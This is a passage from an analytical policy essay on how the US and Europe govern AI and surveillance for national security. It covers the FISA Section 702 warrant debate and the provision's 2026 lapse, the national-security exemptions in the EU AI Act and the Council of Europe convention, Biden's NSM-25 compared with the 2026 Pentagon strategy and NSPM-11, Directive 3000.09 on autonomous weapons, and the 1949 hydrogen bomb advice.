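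Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the FBI's purchases of data. But the FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, which is a reason to limit what it buys, even if it seems odd to deny it data that any advertiser or foreign spy service can get. Foreign spies' access to the data is also a reason to restrict its sale.

The purchases also make official assurances hard to interpret, because the Pentagon and an AI company could both sincerely promise not to conduct mass surveillance and mean different things. Just Security points out that when the Pentagon called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, it assumed that commercial data fall outside the meaning of "surveillance". According to the privacy lawyer Scott, the Pentagon had reportedly wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk location and browsing data, which would explain why the company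 held on to its surveillance exception. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Pentagon deal did not explicitly forbid such analysis.

### The agencies' case against a warrant

A rule about searching collected data would cover what rules about collection miss. The long dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the fullest test of such a rule. Congress added the section in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. A special court, the FISA Court, approves the general procedures once a year. When Americans write to a target, their messages also enter the database, and officials can search it for a particular American. Critics want officials to get a warrant before those searches.

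The agencies first object that warrants take time. An FBI agent who sees foreign hackers discussing an American hospital wants to search for the hospital's name immediately. The agent may also be unable to show probable cause, because the hospital is a victim, not a suspect. In November 2026 the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA warned Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 would put lives at risk. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme.

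Those claims concern the whole programme, and most critics accept that spying on foreigners under it is useful. There is much less evidence that warrantless searches for Americans are useful. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the classified record in 2023 and found "little justification" for the relative value of nearly five million such FBI searches between 2019 and 2022. The government cited only a handful of useful ones. Goitein argues that in each of these the government could apparently have obtained a warrant, asked for the person's consent or used an emergency exception. The hospital would presumably consent to a search.

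A review of past cases cannot show how many useful searches agents would skip if each required a court application. FBI employees told the Justice Department's inspector general that the paperwork already made some colleagues reluctant to search. Goitein replies that a judge could take over much of the work that several layers of internal approval now do.

Defenders also think a warrant is legally unnecessary. CSIS's *Section 702* compares the searches to an FBI agent reading a suspect's tax returns, which the government already holds. The FISA Court has ruled four times that searching the database is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. An argument for requiring a warrant is that police who lawfully seize a phone still need one to look through it. In February 2025 a federal court in New York became the first to require warrants for some Section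 702 searches. The ruling is on appeal, which the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes as the case's second.

Another objection is that public rules can reveal which services an agency can monitor, and a careful target will then stop using them. But officials' wish for secrecy also led Congress to write a much broader law in 2024. Judges had ruled that one type of company, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing, did not have to assist with Section 702 surveillance. To avoid naming it, officials asked for vague wording that now covers almost any business with access to communications equipment. The New York Times revealed the type of company the same month the law passed. The Biden administration promised to apply the wording only to the intended companies, but that promise does not bind later administrations.

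### Do internal reforms work?

The agencies' remaining argument is that existing oversight is enough. The FBI's record offers some support. These are its searches for Americans in Section 702 data:

| Year | Searches | How to read the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Includes repeated searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Counts each search term once; 204,090 with repeats |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Follows further internal changes |
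| 2024 | 5,518 | Omits a search tool that the FBI did not track |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Runs from December 2024 to November 2025 |

The FBI first changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. It then tightened training and approval, and Congress wrote most of these reforms into law in April 2024. According to the official fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), searches fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and 98.9 per cent of those reviewed followed the rules. At that rate, about 80 of the searches in 2025 would have broken them. In March 2022 the government had told the court of more than 278,000 improper searches of FISA data. Agents had searched for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign and 141 people who had protested against the police killing of George Floyd.

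This is a large improvement, and it came mostly from rules the FBI imposed on itself. But the bureau did not know how many searches its agents were running. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that listed everyone in contact with a target and let agents open those people's messages. The FBI had not treated this as searching, so it kept no usable record and did not require the usual approvals. The inspector general could not rule out that some of the searches were improper. AI is likely to cause more disputes over what counts as a search, because a system that reads a whole database and suggests whom to examine does not resemble an agent typing in a name.

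Searches by the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center rose from 4,684 in 2022 to 7,845 in 2024, while the FBI's fell. The Record (2026) reported that the FBI's searches then rose by about a third in 2025, and that the FBI gave no reason in its letter to Congress.

A binding rule did not guarantee compliance either. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in criminal cases. The requirement applied at least 100 times, and the FBI never obtained an order. Critics who want a warrant rule therefore also need someone outside the bureau to check that agents follow it.

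The oversight board had that job until January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one Republican, and the board needs three members to open new investigations or issue reports. Two of the removed members sued and won in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer. When Goitein testified in January 2026, she was still relying on the board's 2023 findings. The FISA Court and the Justice Department's auditors continued to work, but the court usually hears only the government's side, and the auditors belong to the executive branch.

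### The tied vote and the lapse of 2026

In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a tie, 212–212, after opponents argued that it would harm national security. The amendment had exceptions for emergencies, consent and some searches about cyberattacks. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years.

Some opponents argued that requiring warrants would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would let the FBI check first, without a warrant, whether the American had been in contact with a target. Government figures from before the steep fall in searches suggest that this check would eliminate 98 per cent of applications. At that rate, about 150 applications would remain from the 2025 total. The real number would probably be higher, since agents who search more selectively should find something more often. Even so, the objection was much stronger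 when the FBI ran 200,000 searches a year.

The White House wanted Section 702 of FISA extended without changes in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Republican defections in the House defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to ABC News (2026), the House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April for a three-year renewal that would increase criminal penalties for abuse and require the FBI to explain its searches in writing. But the bill would also bar the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, which made it harder to pass in the Senate.

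Congress settled for a 45-day extension of FISA. Wyden agreed after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to seek the release of a secret FISA Court opinion from March (Nextgov/FCW, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). Another short extension failed in June, with opposition from both parties. Representative Pramila Jayapal said a warrant rule would have passed if Republican leaders had allowed a vote (Townhall, 2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) also blamed the leaders for refusing votes on reform. The tie in 2024 makes Jayapal's claim plausible, but nobody has tested it.

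Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, and that companies must still obey them. The FISA Court had approved another year of collection in March, so the Brennan Center calculates that it can continue until 17 March 2027. The months since June therefore do not show whether the country can manage without the programme.

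In November, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, pressed to renew domestic surveillance powers before the newly elected Congress arrived (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One possible route was the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. The matter was still undecided on 18 November.

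Letting the law lapse might not protect Americans' privacy. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, far too many for individual court orders, and many would not meet the stricter test that such orders require. A week before the law lapsed, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley asked the administration to find other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. The agencies already do most of their foreign surveillance under a presidential order, without the FISA Court. If they moved more surveillance under that order, presidential policy would replace limits that Congress had written into law.

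### Two European exemptions

Section 702 at least has limits to argue about. European governments took national security out of their main AI law altogether.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security. The main limit on the exclusion is the word "exclusively". According to the act's preamble, a system sold to both intelligence services and police must comply with the act, and so must a military system later used for police work.

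The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. A separate paragraph excludes national defence without these conditions.

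The convention's "related to" is broader than the AI Act's "exclusively", since a system with several purposes can be related to national security. Unlike the AI Act, the convention also states that human rights law continues to apply. This is a useful reminder to a court, but it adds little protection because states already had those obligations.

### How France and its allies won the exemption

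The European Commission's April 2021 draft exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes, but national governments wanted a broader exemption. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 internal documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting.

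The EU treaty leaves national security to member states, which gave France a serious legal argument. France had also recently faced major terrorist attacks, and its government could reasonably fear that a regulator or court in another country would delay its intelligence services. The published extracts show France's demands more clearly than its reasons for them.

The AI Act's draft exemption soon affected the Council of Europe's talks on an AI convention. In 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired the meetings of EU member states, set out two options for the talks. One was to align the convention with the AI Act by leaving national security out of it, "because national security is excluded from the scope of the AI Act", according to a document that Biometric Update quotes. The AI Act was still more than a year from adoption, so governments could cite an exemption they had not yet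 secured as a reason to include it in the convention.

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places, while governments wanted exceptions for the police. In a note of 24 November, France asked to keep the ability to search for people by signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. At a meeting days later, France and six other states wanted police to be able to use live facial recognition for more types of crime. Greece wanted prisons and border areas left out of the ban. France had also warned that strict rules might drive companies to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

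The final talks began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. One official recalled that negotiators got to the prohibitions at six in the morning, after negotiating all night. The final text lets police use live facial recognition to find missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in 16 types of crime. The country must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start using it and apply for approval within 24 hours.

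None of these safeguards applies to a system that falls under the national security exemption. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could therefore monitor a climate protest by citing national security. The risk is real because the government makes the first judgement about what threatens the nation, but the warning overstates what the law permits. The act covers law enforcement, which normally includes keeping order at a march, and a court could reject a false claim of national security.

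In 2025 Hungary banned Pride events and used facial recognition on people who took part. Tech Policy Press reported that Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption, and civil liberties groups asked the European Commission to act against it for breaking the ordinary ban on such surveillance. A government determined to identify protesters might well try to use the exemption.

### The rules that still apply

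Intelligence agencies in Europe remain subject to national constitutions and to the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention allows a state to interfere with privacy for national security, but only under a clear law and as far as necessary. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk but ruled that Britain's former system lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval. In 2023 it held that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to find him in the Moscow metro.

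In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applies when a government orders phone companies to keep or hand over customer data, even for national security. A government can require general retention of this data only when it faces a serious threat, for a limited time and with independent review. The court also said that EU privacy law on communications does not cover surveillance that a state carries out itself without imposing duties on companies. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam thinks the AI Act's national security exemption conflicts with the court's rulings because it also covers private firms. The conflict is not certain, since the court was interpreting a different law and legislators can choose what a new one covers.

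The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects these other protections to leave the exemptions with little practical effect. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Free University of Brussels, is less optimistic, because oversight usually begins only after a violation. The British case supports her. Campaigners filed the first complaint in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, and waited almost eight years for the final judgment. Without the leaks, they would have had little basis for a complaint. The AI Act, by contrast, requires checks before anyone uses a high-risk system.

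### How common the exemptions are, and what they cost

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also excludes systems used solely for defence or national security. Nobody has a reliable count of such clauses worldwide. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries that host no leading developer. It reports that similar exemptions recur across the group, but it leaves defence and national security out of its data. Agencies often do not publish their rules in these fields, so a rule's absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

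Some intelligence agencies may have strict internal rules on AI that outsiders cannot see, and others may have none. Legislators who want to know whether an exemption is safe have to rely on the agencies that benefit from it. The FBI resisted publishing its search counts for years and began tracking them only after Congress and the FISA Court forced it to. The reported total fell sharply once tracking began, although changes to the FBI's software also contributed.

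The exemptions probably make the least difference where civilian rules are weak. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample legally required companies to evaluate the models they develop. Where no such duty exists, an exemption has no effect for now, but it would matter if the country later adopted one.

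In the EU the loss is more definite, especially for systems with both civilian and security uses. A company can sell one version of its facial recognition software to the police and another to an intelligence service. The police version must meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and normally two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The AI Act imposes none of these requirements on the intelligence version. If the intelligence service passes a name to the police, officers may investigate an innocent person without knowing how often the software is wrong. Intelligence services in different countries can also exchange such leads without a common standard for testing the systems that produced them.

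Under the AI Act, police forces register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Governments could have protected secrecy in intelligence work in a similar way, by placing agencies under the same technical standards with security-cleared inspectors and secret records. This would have met most of the objection that publishing test results would show terrorists and foreign spies how to evade a government's systems. It would not have satisfied a government that rejects any EU role in its intelligence services.

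## Presidential and Pentagon directives: how speed became the rule

The United States wrote AI rules for its security agencies, but only as executive policy. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The White House issued an accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which governed AI in "national security systems", the computers used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The president's budget office set separate rules for civilian agencies. Every federal use of AI was supposed to fall under one set or the other, so an agency outside the civilian rules still had rules to follow, unlike an intelligence service outside the EU's AI Act.

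Two later documents changed this. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made speed the Pentagon's main measure of success, and President Trump's NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The three policies compare as follows:

| | NSM-25's Framework (October 2024) | Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited uses** | Nine, including final decisions on asylum and removing people from critical steps in a nuclear decision | No uses, but no models with ideological "tuning" | Censoring speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
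| **Risk assessment** | Written assessment and realistic tests before any high-impact use | No new assessment; testing is among the possible "blockers" to eliminate | Testing of all systems, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| **Waivers** | A chief AI officer may waive safety practices for a year at a time | A monthly board may waive requirements not set by statute | An agency head may keep a supplier that policy says to drop, for up to a year |
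| **Reporting** | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses to the White House; yearly public count of waivers | Monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary | Supplier waivers to the White House within 30 days; other rules left to a later policy |
| **Supplier terms** | Suppliers describe their training data if the agency cannot see it | "Any lawful use"; new models within 30 days of public release | No supplier able to disable or alter a system without approval |
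| **Who is accountable** | Chief AI officers, governance boards, and privacy and civil liberties officers | One leader for each priority project | Commanders and heads of agencies |

### What the Biden rules required

Some of the nine prohibitions repeated existing law, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully" burden free speech. Others went further, barring agencies from inferring a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a clear warning. Before a strike, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties only after rigorous testing and under trained supervision.

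The list included neither of the limits that Anthropic later defended. The Framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It prohibited tracking people only if the sole reason was that they had exercised their constitutional rights, so it would not have stopped an agency from profiling 5,000 demonstrators while looking for one suspect. There had never been a presidential ban on either practice, so NSPM-11 did not cancel one.

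The Framework did more to control uses that it allowed but considered "high-impact". Before an intelligence agency could use AI to flag travellers as suspected terrorists, for example, officials had to write down the expected benefits, the likely failures and why AI would do the job better than other methods. They also had to test the system in realistic conditions, look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The officers who used it needed training in how it fails and a way to report misuse.

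Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin the safety practices. Trump took office three months before that deadline and on his first day revoked the executive order that had called for NSM-25. He left NSM-25 itself in place for another sixteen months, so the practices came due under an administration that later described its predecessors' policies as "undue bureaucracy". Agencies sent their inventories of high-impact uses to the White House but did not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many complied.

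### How much agencies could waive

Biden's rules were also more flexible than their list of prohibitions suggests. Breaking Defense (2024) judged that they were meant to regulate sensitive uses of AI without slowing the technology race with China, and noted that agencies could waive some or all of the safeguards. The chief AI officer of the agency that wanted the system could grant a waiver if a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That officer decided what was unacceptable and could renew the waiver every year. An agency could therefore have used a high-impact system for years without the required tests while complying with the policy.

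Even so, each waiver applied to a particular system and needed written reasons. The chief AI officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the agency head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to publish the number of waivers each year. The nine prohibitions could not be waived. The older policy could therefore do little to stop an agency determined to avoid testing, but it would have recorded how often agencies did so.

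Biden also made the race argument. He warned in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the formal text of NSM-25, that the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless the government used AI with "responsible speed". Both administrations wanted the military to adopt AI faster, but they differed on how much checking should come first and who had to justify a delay.

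### A board to remove barriers

Hegseth issued his strategy as one of three memoranda and followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and send other obstacles to senior officials for a quick decision.

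The possible obstacles include testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules, as well as authorisations to operate, the security approvals a system needs before it runs on a military network. In the speech, Hegseth said that barriers in several of these areas "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported. An operational risk is one that a commander weighs against the success of a mission, so the label puts a delay caused by slow testing on the same scale as a malfunction.

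There is a good argument for treating delay as a risk. If a system that spots incoming drones arrives five months late because two offices ran the same security review, soldiers may die in those months, and no accident report will mention the review. Hegseth also told officials to accept one another's approvals more readily, which could save time without reducing safety. But to weigh delay against malfunction, officials must estimate both. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and "mission impact", but none specifically of errors or accidents, although officials could count these under mission impact.

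The word "non-statutory" gives the board very wide power, because most American limits on military AI are not in statutes. A Pentagon board presumably cannot override the president, but Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy. The directive reserves waivers of its weapons review for the deputy secretary, and Hegseth did not specify whether the board could grant them too. Michael is responsible for removing such barriers, and his own office also has a seat in that review. The board cannot waive what Congress has required, such as operational testing before a major weapons programme enters full production, but much AI software is not part of such a programme.

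### Seven projects and a new meaning for "responsible AI"

To set the pace, the Department of War chose seven projects:

- *Swarm Forge* pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI.
- *Agent Network* develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- *Ender's Foundry* builds simulations.
- *Open Arsenal* aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
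- *Project Grant* applies AI to deterrence.
- *GenAI.mil* offers commercial models to three million staff.
- *Enterprise Agents* automates office work.

Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month and had six months to give users a first demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three follow-on projects. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's work on AI, ranks these by "speed and impact". A project leader who spends an extra month on testing is likely to fall in the ranking, even if nobody has ordered less testing.

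The same incentives apply to office agents and to AI in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. If an office agent fails, someone may have to redo a spreadsheet, but an error in the kill chain can kill the wrong people. Hegseth asked for "criteria for robust experimentation", which could distinguish between the two kinds of project, but he set no stricter schedule for those involving force.

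His demand for the newest models creates a similar difficulty. Suppliers must be able to deliver a model to the Pentagon within 30 days of its public release. This makes sense for software that summarises documents, since a newer model may be more accurate. But under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon whose algorithms change substantially may need a new senior review before development and another before use. Officials would struggle to complete both in a month. Exempting weapons from the schedule would avoid the conflict, but the strategy does not do so.

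Hegseth also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the department adopted five ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Under the heading of responsible AI, the 2026 strategy requires "objectively truthful" answers and models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and it directs officials to bring existing guidance into line. It does not expressly repeal the 2020 principles. Officials already followed the older guidelines unevenly, according to a congressional watchdog's findings that NPR reported in October.

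The demand for truthful answers addresses a real danger, because a model trained to avoid awkward facts could badly mislead an intelligence analyst. But Hegseth grouped that problem with suppliers' usage policies, which are different. A model that refuses to help plan an attack has not told its user anything false, though an army may have other good reasons to reject it.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

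The White House's NSPM-11 extended the emphasis on speed to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The memorandum has four "pillars". *Adoption* means removing unnecessary barriers and making the most advanced models available "without delay". *Adaptation* means modifying commercial or open-source AI, and building systems inside government where commercial products are inadequate. *Assurance* covers reliability and control, and *accountability* covers civil liberties and the responsibility of commanders.

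The memorandum's assurance pillar contains more safety policy than critics sometimes acknowledge. It requires every AI system the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, whereas the Framework's main safeguards applied only to high-impact uses and those affecting federal staff. A robust system keeps performing outside its intended conditions. A controllable one lets people monitor what it does and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to what many AI safety researchers ask for. Agencies must also prioritize research on these qualities.

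The Biden administration told officials not to use a high-impact AI system that failed its tests. NSPM-11 requires "rigorous" testing but sets no pass mark and does not specify what should happen after a failure. It left the details to a governance policy due within 90 days, which was to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". Those rules, which the Trump administration issued in April 2025, require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. If officials copied them closely, the policy would restore much of the Framework's procedure.

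NSPM-11's rule against companies being able to disable military systems also covers degrading or materially changing them without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from withdrawing a model during an operation. A company that discovered a dangerous fault would also need approval before fixing it, and the memorandum sets no deadline for the government to answer. A sensible contract could require an answer within hours.

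The order to drop companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars also applies where they are only subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract "for convenience", which requires no fault by the supplier, or "for default", which means holding the supplier at fault and can leave it liable for extra costs. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advises AI companies to watch for the four pillars becoming contract requirements.

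The wording could cover many kinds of conduct. A supplier that repeatedly delivered unreliable models would violate the assurance pillar, and one that helped an agency spy unlawfully would violate the accountability pillar. Since the memorandum followed the dispute with Anthropic, companies will probably read it as a warning against refusing military uses. The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal is not enough for a finding against a company, but the text doesn't specify how many are, and it includes no procedure for contesting the finding.

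Under Biden, a waiver let an agency use AI without following a safety practice, whereas under NSPM-11 it lets an agency keep a supplier that the president's policy says it should drop. The one-year limit and the duty to report to the White House are similar, but the rule being waived now protects the government from its suppliers.

### The administration's reasons

*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, justified replacing NSM-25 by accusing the older policy of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging "dangerous single-vendor dependencies that left our warfighters exposed". In the memorandum, Trump added that rivals were deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, while American bureaucracy slowed adoption.

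Dependence on one supplier was a problem. Trump had given some agencies six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that it was hard to replace. An army that can use several models is less vulnerable if one supplier refuses to cooperate, goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or releases a faulty model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. NSPM-11 also allows open-source models, which the government can run itself without a supplier's permission.

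It is less clear that NSM-25 caused the dependence. The Framework did not direct agencies to rely on one company. Strict approval rules can favour a supplier that has already passed them, and the administration could fairly argue that lighter rules help others enter the market. But having eight suppliers weakens the case for strict terms against each, because an agency that can switch models has less to fear from any one company's refusal.

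The complaint about ideology has some basis in the text, since the Framework told chief AI officers to "promote equity and inclusion" in their agencies' AI governance. Trump could have deleted that instruction and kept the tests, waiver counts and inventories, which did not depend on it.

Outside groups disagreed about the memorandum. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed its plans for updated policies and technical staff. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. That criticism fits the surveillance clause, which prohibits only what is unauthorised or unlawful, but it fits less well with the requirement for controllable systems, which the memorandum added.

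### Accountability through the chain of command

Biden spread responsibility among chief AI officers, governance boards and privacy officials. NSPM-11 puts it on "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies". Soldiers have reason to prefer this, because a commander knows they will be held responsible for a system, while several committees can each assume that another has checked it. Commanders are also subject to military law, and elected leaders can dismiss them.

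The weakness is that a commander who wants a system also judges whether it is fit to use. Commanders are rarely software specialists, and a model can fail in ways its users cannot detect. The memorandum contains no penalty and does not use the word "personally", although Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised it as making commanders "personally accountable". The Framework's privacy officers had to report on their oversight every year and publish as much as secrecy allowed. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent duty, but the governance policy could add one.

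### How Directive 3000.09 works

In November 2012, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. The group had published its own report on such weapons two days before Carter signed the directive.

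The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not require a person to approve every strike. An officer who sends a weapon to a particular area for an hour, knowing what it will attack there, may have exercised enough judgment when planning the mission.

Most weapons with some autonomy need no special approval. Applying the definitions in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) to some invented examples shows where the line falls:

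| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has chosen | No | A person selected the target |
| A drone that attacks any tank of a certain model it finds | Yes | A model of tank is a class of targets, so the drone selects the individual one |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision | No | The directive exempts supervised local defence against objects |
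| A supervised gun that fires on people approaching a base | Yes | That exemption does not cover human targets |
| A program that attacks computer networks on its own | No | The directive does not apply to cyber operations |

When a weapon does need review, the senior officials must verify before formal development that it will operate only within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or request instructions if it cannot. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the project must have a plan for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review. Before troops receive the weapon, three officials check the test results, the training and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The written requirements are demanding, but all the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon.

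The waiver for "urgent military need" is looser than the one in Biden's Framework. The directive does not define the phrase, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a public count of waivers. The Pentagon must tell Congress about waivers, which partly makes up for these omissions.

The 2023 rewrite added no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported, though it grew from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart, a working group to advise the reviewers and the ethical principles of 2020. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called it "not a major policy change" and said that it did not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Pentagon would not have kept the directive for so long if it objected to every limit, but the directive is easy to accept because the Pentagon's own officials decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

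### The revision due in September 2026

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Trump wanted the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. His order does not require Hegseth to keep or remove the phrase about human judgment.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona saw a danger in the timetable and asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risk to American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The review also protects the troops using the weapon, who may be near it when it fails.

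A revision could also make the directive stricter. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets. Depending on the wording, projects such as Agent Network and major updates to the models they use could then need senior review. If so, Hegseth would have to choose between that review and his 30-day schedule.

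The update was still pending in late July. The press has not reported a new version since the September deadline, so the public doesn't know what changed, if anything. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the text without publicity. It must notify the armed services committees of any change, so some members of Congress will probably learn of a new version before the public does.

### Why one policy lasted and the other did not

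NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, and Biden was president for only the first 88. Directive 3000.09 has lasted since 2012 under presidents of both parties. Both were issued as executive policy, so a safeguard's legal form does not determine how long it lasts. The directive bans no weapon and leaves the Pentagon's own officials in charge. NSM-25 prohibited some uses, gave civil liberties officials a role and came from a president whose successor had promised to repeal his AI order. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that executive safeguards last as long as the people they restrain find them acceptable.

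Executive policy let Biden write detailed rules for secret systems without waiting for Congress, and it lets a president correct a mistake quickly. But a later president could cancel Trump's requirements, including the one that AI be controllable, just as easily.

Congress also backed one of Biden's nine prohibitions. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, it declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 could not repeal that. A Senate committee has since approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If those rules became law, they would protect more of the policy from repeal by memorandum.

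## What happened to outside safety advice and independent testing

Advice has even less force than a directive, because an official can disregard it without cancelling anything. The best-documented case of scientists advising against a weapon began in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Some American physicists and politicians responded by calling for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super".

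### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build the Super. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and heard from several military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

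None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme, though they did not oppose nuclear weapons. In the same report they asked for more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and an urgent study of how to make more bomb material. They put the Super's chance of success within five years at better than even, although only a full test could show whether a design worked.

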